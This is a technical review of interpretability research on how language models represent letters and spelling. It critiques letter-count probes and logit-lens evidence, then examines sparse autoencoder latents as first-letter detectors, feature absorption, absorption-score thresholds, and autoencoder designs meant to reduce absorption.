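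The 80 percent and the 33 percent come from different tests, though. The models had to distinguish counts of one, two and three. The probes' data include words without the letter, and include higher counts only when at least 1,000 words have them. A letter like Q almost never occurs twice in a word, so its probe probably only distinguished words with Q from words without it, where chance is 50 percent. The probes' average therefore partly measures whether a letter is present, which was already known to be decodable.

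A more basic problem is that a linear probe can do the counting itself. Suppose the activations encode separately whether each position contains an E. If $x_p$ is 1 when position $p$ has an E and 0 otherwise, the count is

$$n = \sum_p x_p.$$

In "element", the e's at positions 1, 3 and 5 contribute 1 each, for a total of 3. A linear probe can do this addition itself, so it could read the count from a network that never adds anything up. A classifier with one output per count can do this too, because the score $cn - c^2/2$ is highest when the class $c$ equals the count $n$. But to answer a question about the count, the model has to identify the letter in the question, collect its occurrences and turn the total into a number.

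Hou and colleagues' probes on Qwen-2.5-7B fit this alternative. Their probe predicted the counts of all letters in a string from its last token. Its score was low at the embedding, which contains no information about the earlier tokens, then rose sharply within the first two or three layers. The last token evidently collects information about the earlier tokens in these layers. That information could be their letters, or even just which tokens they were, without any count.

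Datta and colleagues also used each probe only on prompts about its own letter. A better test would be to ask the model how many Ps a word has and probe for the number of Es. If the E count were just as decodable as when the prompt asks about E, the question about E could not have produced the count.

Acharya and colleagues used a single probe for all letters, so it has to give the count of whichever letter the prompt names. In the final version of their counting task, the best of the 16 models scored 66.3 percent, where the floor was 40.4 percent.

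Even that score may not reflect counting. Every word in this version has exactly two repeats, so it contains either one letter three times, like "element", or two letters twice, like "letters". The answer "three" is possible only for the first kind of word, and "two" only for the second. A probe that detected only the kind of word, and not the letter in the question, could output "three" for every word of the first kind and "two" for every word of the second. It would be right whenever the answer was two or three, which is 66.7 percent of the test. No model did better than this, so the scores don't show that any model had matched the letter in the question to the word's spelling. Adding this rule to the nuisance floor would settle whether the scores reflect counting.

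The gap between probe and model was also much smaller in this version. With three worked examples in the prompt, the probe was about 10 points more accurate than the model's answers, in both the smallest and the largest models. The gap of nearly 50 points in Datta and colleagues' experiment is therefore probably due in large part to the choice of words and classes. The evidence so far shows that the activations contain enough spelling information for a probe to compute the count, but not that the model has computed it.

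### Late layers and the correct answer

Datta and colleagues also argue that late layers suppress the correct count. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer to see what the model would answer if it stopped there. At each layer they measured

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{the model's final answer}) - P(\text{correct answer})$$

on about 100 questions that the model got wrong. The gap widened mostly in the last two layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP of the second-to-last layer added about 4 percentage points, the attention heads of the last layer 9 and its MLP 8. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, nearly all of the effect came from the last layer's MLP, which added 7.5 points.

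This doesn't establish suppression, because the gap had to widen somewhere. $\Delta_p$ is positive at the output by definition when the answer is wrong, but it can be close to zero in earlier layers because the activations don't yet favor any number. Suppose the right answer is 2, and an intermediate layer gives "1" and "2" a probability of 1 percent each. If the final layer gives them 50 and 30 percent, the gap has grown from 0 to 20 points, even though the correct answer has become 30 times as likely.

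Looking only at wrong answers also makes a general bias look like suppression of the correct answer. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answers "1", so its last layers presumably favor "1" for both "kit" and "element". The same components help the model answer correctly when it is asked how many Ks are in "kit".

Datta and colleagues provide some independent support with experiments that patch activations between prompts differing in the word or the letter. Copying the output of one late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B from the source prompt into the other prompt reduced the model's preference for the source prompt's correct answer by 10 to 15 percent of the difference between the two prompts. But they used only pairs in which the model already favored that answer on the source prompt, and such pairs are an unusual sample for a model that performs at chance.

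A more direct test is to replace the output of the suspected components with its average over many prompts and see whether the model counts better. If the components only suppress a correct answer, accuracy should rise well above 33 percent on words where the letter occurs two or three times, without a similar drop on words where it occurs once. If they mainly add a bias toward "1", removing them may only change which number the model guesses.

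### How models learn to spell

Training text reveals which letters a token contains only where a word is spelled out. Kaushal and Mahowald found that rare tokens were, if anything, slightly easier to probe than frequent ones, which counts against the idea that models learn spelling mainly from common words written letter by letter.

Sato and Sasano investigated the sources of letter information by training nanoGPT on about 13 billion tokens of web text and on two altered versions of that text. In the first, they replaced each word with a fixed random string, so "she" might become "wij" everywhere. This preserves grammar and meaning but breaks their connection with spelling. In the second, they replaced every letter with a new random letter each time it occurred, which leaves no language to learn. The table gives the accuracy of a probe for letter presence, where chance is 50 percent.

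| Training text | Words split into pieces | Whole words as tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| Fixed random string for each word | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| New random letters every time | 58.2% | 50.0% |

When each token was a whole word, the model learned about letters only from links between spelling and meaning or grammar. Word endings provide one such link. Reducing words to their dictionary forms before training, which removes endings like the plural "-s", lowered accuracy from 61.2 to 58.2 percent. Stripping endings such as "-ful" and "-tion" as well lowered it to 57.3 percent.

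The 58.2 percent for random letters is more surprising, since that text contains no regularities. The information must come from the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The tokenizer in this experiment starts from single letters and joins neighboring pairs in a fixed order of priority. If joining "b" and "c" comes before joining "c" and "d", "abcd" becomes "a" and "bcd", but with the opposite priority it becomes "ab" and "cd". Which tokens appear next to each other therefore depends on the letters inside them, so a model that learns to predict the next token also learns something about those letters.

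To confirm this, Sato and Sasano built a tokenizer whose vocabulary contains every string of one to three letters. After training on random letters, the probe scored 62.4 percent. When they randomly swapped tokens for others of the same length after splitting, which destroys the traces of the joining rules, accuracy fell to 50.1 percent.

English spelling provides another clue because it restricts which pieces can follow each other within a word. Sato and Sasano cut ordinary text into pieces of three letters, so "enterprise" became "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". The probe scored 80.3 percent on pieces from later in a word but only 50.1 percent on pieces that begin one. They attribute the difference to a first piece having no earlier piece to constrain it. This is only a partial explanation, since the letters of a first piece also restrict what can come next.

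Kaushal and Mahowald suggest that models also learn about letters from inconsistent splitting of words into tokens. GPT models have a single token for "dictionary" after a space, but split the word into "d" and "ictionary" without one. A long word like this has over 200 splits on average, counting its inflected forms and misspellings, and letter information would help a model relate them. In a test with simple word vectors, splitting 5 percent of words at random raised the probe's F1 from 63.2 to 66.0. Splitting half of them lowered it to 62.3, perhaps because each token then appeared too rarely in training.

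It's less clear how much spelling helps a model predict words. Itzhak and Levy trained one RoBERTa-Large model starting from the embeddings that already encoded spelling and another starting from random embeddings. After 1,000 steps, the two models' losses on held-out text never differed by more than 0.01. They suggest that ordinary training quickly teaches a model all the spelling it needs. But the losses would also be this close if predicting words required very little spelling, and they don't report whether the first model kept the spelling information it started with.

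### Letter tasks in models that write out their reasoning

A model that answers in a single token has to process the letters entirely inside the network. Reasoning models write intermediate steps before answering, so they can spell the word out first. Hou and colleagues compared both kinds on ten practical tasks. In one task, the model both turns a text into a log of keystrokes and reconstructs a text from such a log, including the use of backspace.

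| Model | Text to keystrokes | Keystrokes to text | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% | 0% | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 0% | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 95% | 94% | 2,102 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 99% | 100% | 1,011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2% | 0% | 1,279 |

GPT-5 had difficulty encoding and decoding Morse code and simple letter-shift ciphers. It produced a perfect result only 40 percent of the time, although its outputs were on average 96 percent similar to the correct text. Stronger models have since appeared, so GPT-5's scores probably understate what the best models can do now.

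The improvement depends on the amount of reasoning and the model. When look-alike characters replaced letters in a text, OpenAI's o4-mini restored the text perfectly in 20 percent of cases at its low reasoning setting and 47 percent at its high one. But a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to reason in the style of DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the ordinary version on most tasks. On a task that involved copying and converting genetic sequences, its performance peaked at about 2,000 tokens of reasoning and then declined.

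When a model spells a word out, each letter becomes its own token. Once it has written "k i t", the K is as easy to decode as it is from the input units of the small word network. An experimenter testing a reasoning model should therefore probe the original word before the model spells it, because a probe that reads later activations may find only the letters the model has already written.

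## Testing sparse autoencoder latents as letter detectors

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, and training a probe requires labeled examples. Sparse autoencoders, which Tiwari and colleagues used to decompose their truth probe, are meant to avoid both problems. These added networks learn without labels to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions out of thousands. Their hidden units are called latents. Many latents seem to detect one recognizable thing, and some seem to detect a word's first letter. Researchers can check this because a word's first letter is known with certainty.

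### Encoder, decoder and penalty

If $h$ is an activation vector from the language model, the autoencoder computes its latents $f$ and a reconstruction $\hat h$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either silent or positive. Training minimizes

$$L = \|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i.$$

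The first part penalizes reconstruction error. The second part, the sparsity penalty, grows with the total activation of the latents, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active. Top-K autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the K most active latents for each input. For both kinds of autoencoder, L0 is the average number of active latents per input.

Each latent has two directions. Its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when it is active, much as a probe's weights determine its score. Its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

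The argument for using latents instead of neurons is that superposition makes each neuron respond to many features, while an autoencoder with 16,000 latents has room for a separate latent for each feature. However, training optimizes only for accurate reconstruction with a penalty for using many latents at once. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly without explaining anything.

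### Latents compared with probes

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested the Gemma Scope autoencoders, which Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2 and released. Each prompt gave a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then a new word. They recorded Gemma-2-2B's residual stream at the new word's token and trained 26 logistic-regression probes on it, one per letter, holding out a fifth of the tokens for testing. For each letter, they chose the latent whose encoder direction made the smallest angle with the probe's weights. Usually only one or two latents were plausible candidates, and choosing by sparse probing with a single latent gave nearly the same results.

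No autoencoder's latents matched the probes' F1. Autoencoders with a low L0 tended to have latents with high precision and low recall, which were rarely wrong when they activated but missed many words. A high L0 had the opposite effect. Average F1 was best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, but the best L0 varied by letter. Rare letters like Z did best at the lowest L0.

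The comparison favors the probes, which were trained with labels for this exact task. But the latents may do worse even when a probe is trained on them with labels. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites work by Kantamneni and colleagues in which such probes did worse than ordinary logistic regression, including when data were scarce or labels noisy.

Low recall can have a harmless cause called feature splitting. In one autoencoder for the first layer, one latent responded to lowercase L and another to capital L. Each missed many L words, but together they detected the letter well. Chanin and colleagues look for splits by adding latents to a sparse probe one at a time, and count a new latent as part of the split if it raises F1 by more than 0.03. For L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08 and each later one by less than 0.01.

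### The missing S in "short"

Latent 6510 of a layer-3 autoencoder detects tokens that begin with S with an F1 of 0.81, but it does not activate on the token "short", even though the probe detects the S in that token and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", activates instead.

The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But on "short", latent 1085 is about five times as active as latent 6510 normally is, so it contributes about as much of the S direction as latent 6510 does. Chanin and colleagues set each latent to zero in turn and measured how far the model's score for S fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Zeroing latent 1085 lowered this relative score by more than 6, while zeroing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. After they removed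 the probe's direction from latent 1085, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

They call this feature absorption, when a latent specific to one word represents the letter for that word in place of the general latent. The words that the general latent misses follow no rule that a person would guess, unlike a split into capital and lowercase letters.

### Why sparsity rewards absorption

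Suppose that the activation vector of every K word contains a "begins with K" direction of length 1, and that "kit" also contains a direction of its own, at right angles and of the same length. In these two coordinates, "kite" is (1, 0) and "kit" is (1, 1). Two different autoencoders can reconstruct both words perfectly:

| | K latent adds | "kit" latent adds | Active for "kite" | Active for "kit" | Penalty for "kit" |
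|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | K latent | both | 2λ |
| Absorption | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | K latent | "kit" latent | λ |

In the second autoencoder, the K latent has encoder weights of 1 and −1, so its activation is 1 for "kite" and 0 for "kit". Its decoder direction is still exactly "begins with K", so inspecting that direction does not reveal the exception.

Many autoencoders fix the length of decoder directions at 1. The "kit" latent then needs an activation of 1.41, which is still penalized less than a total activation of 2 without absorption. Top-K autoencoders have no sparsity penalty, but absorption frees one of their K active latents to represent something else.

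Chanin and colleagues prove the general case. If a share $p$ of inputs are "kit", a share $q$ are other K words, and $\delta$ is the degree of absorption from 0 to 1, the penalty is

$$\lambda\,[\,p(2-\delta)+q\,].$$

It falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, by an amount proportional to $p$, so common words should be the most affected. If they are, a recall score that counts each distinct token once understates how often the K latent fails to activate in ordinary text.

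They also trained small autoencoders on four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one, the general feature's latent did not activate if the specific feature was present. When the general feature varied in strength, its latent sometimes still activated weakly in these cases, at 0.22 instead of 1, which they call partial absorption.

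*HiPACE* (2026) uses the word for nearly the reverse problem, in which a shared "fruit" direction replaces the latents for apple, banana and pear. It derives the sparsity penalty above which the shared direction gives a lower loss, $\lambda_c = \alpha^2 k/(k-1)$, where $k$ members of the family are active at once and $\alpha$ is the size of what distinguishes them. A single token is only one word, so $k$ is 1. There is then no finite threshold, so the result doesn't explain the missing S.

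The inputs that activate a latent most can't show which inputs it fails to respond to, as with the butterfly unit in AlexNet. If a K latent is active on 70 of 100 words that begin with K and on nothing else, its top 60 examples all begin with K, and the absorption shows only in its recall of 0.7.

### The absorption score

The original measure of absorption counts tokens for which the probe correctly identifies the letter, none of the letter's main latents activate, and removing one other latent harms the model's answer far more than removing any other. That latent's effect must be at least 1.0 larger than the next largest, and its cosine similarity with the probe must be above 0.025. The measure doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the end of the prompt, so removing latents at the word's position has little effect. It also misses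 partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the letter together.

Karvonen and colleagues replaced the removals with a calculation that works at any layer:

1. Train a logistic-regression probe for each letter on 80 percent of the tokens, and scale its weights to length 1, giving $p$.
2. Find the letter's main latents by sparse probing. Start with the best one and add another, up to ten in all, as long as F1 rises by more than 0.03.
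3. For each test token that the probe classifies correctly, compute each latent's contribution to the probe's direction, $c_i = f_i\,(d_i\cdot p)$, where $d_i$ is its decoder direction scaled to length 1.
4. Check that the main latents contribute less in total than the whole activation vector does, which is $h\cdot p$. If they don't, the token scores 0.
5. Add up the positive contributions of the other latents that qualify as absorbing, and compute

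$$\text{absorption} = \frac{C_{\text{absorbing}}}{C_{\text{absorbing}} + C_{\text{main}}}.$$

6. Average this over all the test tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

Three more thresholds determine which latents qualify in step 5: a minimum cosine similarity with the probe, a minimum share of $h\cdot p$ that the absorbing latents must supply together, and a maximum number of absorbing latents. Karvonen and colleagues list these as −1, 0 and the size of the dictionary. These values exclude only the negative contributions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) describes the same benchmark as allowing at most three absorbing latents, which must each have a similarity of at least 0.1 and together supply at least 40 percent of $h\cdot p$.

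The difference matters. Suppose $h\cdot p$ is 10 for "kit". The main K latents contribute 6, a "kit" latent contributes 3, twenty barely aligned latents contribute 0.1 each, and the rest contribute −1. With the first set of thresholds, the absorption score is 5/11, or 0.45. With the second it is zero, because the "kit" latent supplies only 30 percent. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the thresholds match. (Some published charts also show 1 minus the score, so that higher is better.)

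### Width and sparsity

On Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption increased with the number of latents in nearly every design and decreased as L0 rose. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, examined 36 of the same autoencoders on 168,964 tokens. They counted a token as absorbed only if all the main latents were inactive and another latent supplied at least 40 percent of the probe's direction. Averaged over letters, absorption was 22 to 32 percent in Top-K autoencoders with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 20 to 40, and at most 2.4 percent in every Top-K autoencoder with an L0 of 160 or more.

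A latent with low absorption can still be a poor letter detector. The absorbed share in this table pools all tokens, so common letters count for more than in the averages above. Precision and F1 are for the main latent most closely aligned with the probe.

| Autoencoder | L0 | Tokens absorbed | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K, 4,000 latents | 40 | 4% | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Top-K, 65,000 latents | 40 | 41% | 0.80 | 0.39 |
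| Top-K, 65,000 latents | 160 | 3% | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Top-K, 65,000 latents | 640 | 0% | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| ReLU, 65,000 latents | 187 | 12% | 0.56 | 0.59 |

At an L0 of 640, nothing is absorbed, because a letter's main latent is almost always active when a more specific one is. But the main latent is no longer specific to its letter. On average, it responds to at least half the tokens of each of about nine letters.

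Very sparse ReLU autoencoders have little absorption for a different reason. They hardly have a letter detector to absorb from, because their main latents were active on only 9 to 70 percent of a letter's tokens and no other latent covered the rest. This may also explain why Karvonen and colleagues rank ReLU designs worst for absorption, while Zhang and colleagues find at most 7.8 percent. Without a minimum share, many weakly aligned latents can add up to a high score. *Tree SAE* (2026) treats a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 is above 0.4. That excludes latents that barely detect the letter, but absorption also lowers F1, and the average F1 in the table's row with the most absorption is 0.39, so the cut-off could also discard the worst cases of absorption.

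Latents that respond to most tokens beginning with a letter are rarely specific to those tokens. For each letter, Zhang and colleagues took the most specific latent that was active on at least 70 percent of the tokens beginning with it. Only 5 percent of the latents chosen this way had the letter at the start of at least 70 percent of the tokens they were active on. Choosing the latent with the best F1 instead gave the same figure. The latents were much more likely to respond to tokens with the letter in second position than to tokens with it in neither of the first two positions. Zhang and colleagues describe the learned feature as roughly "the letter near the start", but their examples suggest that this description is incomplete. The B latent also responds to "getBean" and "listBox", where the B comes later but begins a word inside the token.

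Their results also complicate the explanation of absorption. In the "kit" example, the absorbing latent responds only to a K word, but in the real autoencoders, about half of the tokens that activated an absorbing latent began with other letters. One latent that replaced the main S latent on 306 tokens seemed to detect "st", and was also active on "estanding". The encoder also hadn't always learned to suppress the main latent on absorbed words. In Top-K autoencoders that kept only the 20 most active latents, the main latent would have been positive on 85 to 96 percent of the tokens where a more specific latent replaced it, but it didn't rank in the top 20.

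### Designs meant to reduce absorption

A Matryoshka autoencoder contains nested dictionaries of increasing size. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that the earliest latents have to reconstruct the input on their own, which encourages them to capture broad features. If an early K latent failed to activate on "kit", the smallest dictionary's reconstruction of that word would lack the K. Karvonen and colleagues found that this design had the least absorption on Gemma-2-2B, though it reconstructed the input somewhat less accurately.

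The advantage did not carry over to GPT-2 Small. Dalili and Mahdavi compared Matryoshka with two Top-K designs and with their own, SASA, which switches groups of six directions on and off together. The table covers dictionaries of 24,576 directions and gives the percentage of tokens on which the main latents were all inactive and another latent detected the letter instead.

| Design | L0 = 60 | L0 = 120 | L0 = 240 |
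|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 22.0 | 22.8 | 17.8 |
| Batch Top-K | 14.8 | 21.4 | 28.1 |
| Matryoshka | 19.3 | 35.0 | 46.6 |
| SASA | 16.3 | 8.7 | 7.8 |

In two of the designs, absorption rose with L0, the opposite of the trend on Gemma. Model size may be the reason. Karvonen and colleagues also saw different patterns on the small Pythia-160M and suggest that small models encode properties like spelling less robustly.

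SASA had the lowest absorption rate in eight of the nine combinations of width and L0 that Dalili and Mahdavi tested. It had the lowest fractional score, which includes partial absorption, in only four. It also reconstructed the activations slightly less well, and written explanations predicted the activity of its groups less accurately than the activity of ordinary latents. In a separate comparison on Mistral-7B, SASA cut absorption from 17.0 to 4.4 percent, but the two autoencoders also differed in width, L0 and amount of training.

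*C$^{2}$R* (2026), which adds a consistency term to training, reports the least absorption among designs that reconstruct well, a group that excludes Matryoshka. It is therefore unclear whether any design reduces absorption without making something else worse. Small differences between designs may also be noise. Chanin found that for most of the benchmark's other measures, variation between and within training runs was larger than the differences between similar designs. He left absorption out of that audit because it is a diagnostic for one specific failure.

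### The probe as ground truth

The absorption score uses the probe's direction to represent the letter. If the K probe relies partly on the K sound, a latent for words that begin with that sound contributes to the probe's direction, and the score counts that latent as absorbing the letter. The K latent then looks incomplete because it doesn't supply information about sound. The autoencoder would therefore score worse for correctly separating spelling from sound.

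Testing the probe on held-out tokens doesn't rule this out. The probe Zhang and colleagues used was right on 95.8 percent of test tokens, but they split the vocabulary at random within each letter, so "dog" can be in the training set and "dogs" in the test set.

The probe may also detect a letter that the model no longer uses. For "short", the removal experiment shows that the S in latent 1085 affected the answer. Karvonen and colleagues left out this experiment so that they could score every layer. In Gemma-2-2B's later layers, a probe can still find the letter at the word's token after the model has copied it elsewhere. A high absorption score there describes how the autoencoder divides up the probe's direction, but not how the model answers.

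The probe may matter less for comparing autoencoders. Zhang and colleagues also measured absorption from labels alone, by counting tokens on which no main latent was active but a latent specific to some of the letter's tokens was. Across Top-K autoencoders, this measure correlated at 0.975 with the probe-based rate, and at 0.993 when they also chose the main latents without the probe.

The probe is still useful for excluding words whose first letter the model barely encodes, since misses on those words should not count against the autoencoder. The B latents, for instance, often missed Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber". For the most common kind of letter latent, the probe identified the first letter correctly on only 36 percent of the tokens the latent missed, compared with 97 percent of those it detected.

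Chanin and colleagues also tested directly whether the model uses the letter latents. They set the latent for a token's true first letter to zero and the latent for a random new letter to its average activation on words that begin with that letter. This is close to the exchange that the GPT-J study lacked, because the new letter's signal has a normal size. In the best autoencoders, at layers 7 to 9, the model's answer shifted substantially toward the new letter on average, but it changed completely for some tokens and not at all for others.

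Absorption could explain some of the failures. For "short", the S latent is already zero and latent 1085 supplies the S direction, so setting the S latent to zero changes nothing. An experimenter could test this explanation by also removing the S direction from latent 1085 and checking whether the edit then succeeds.
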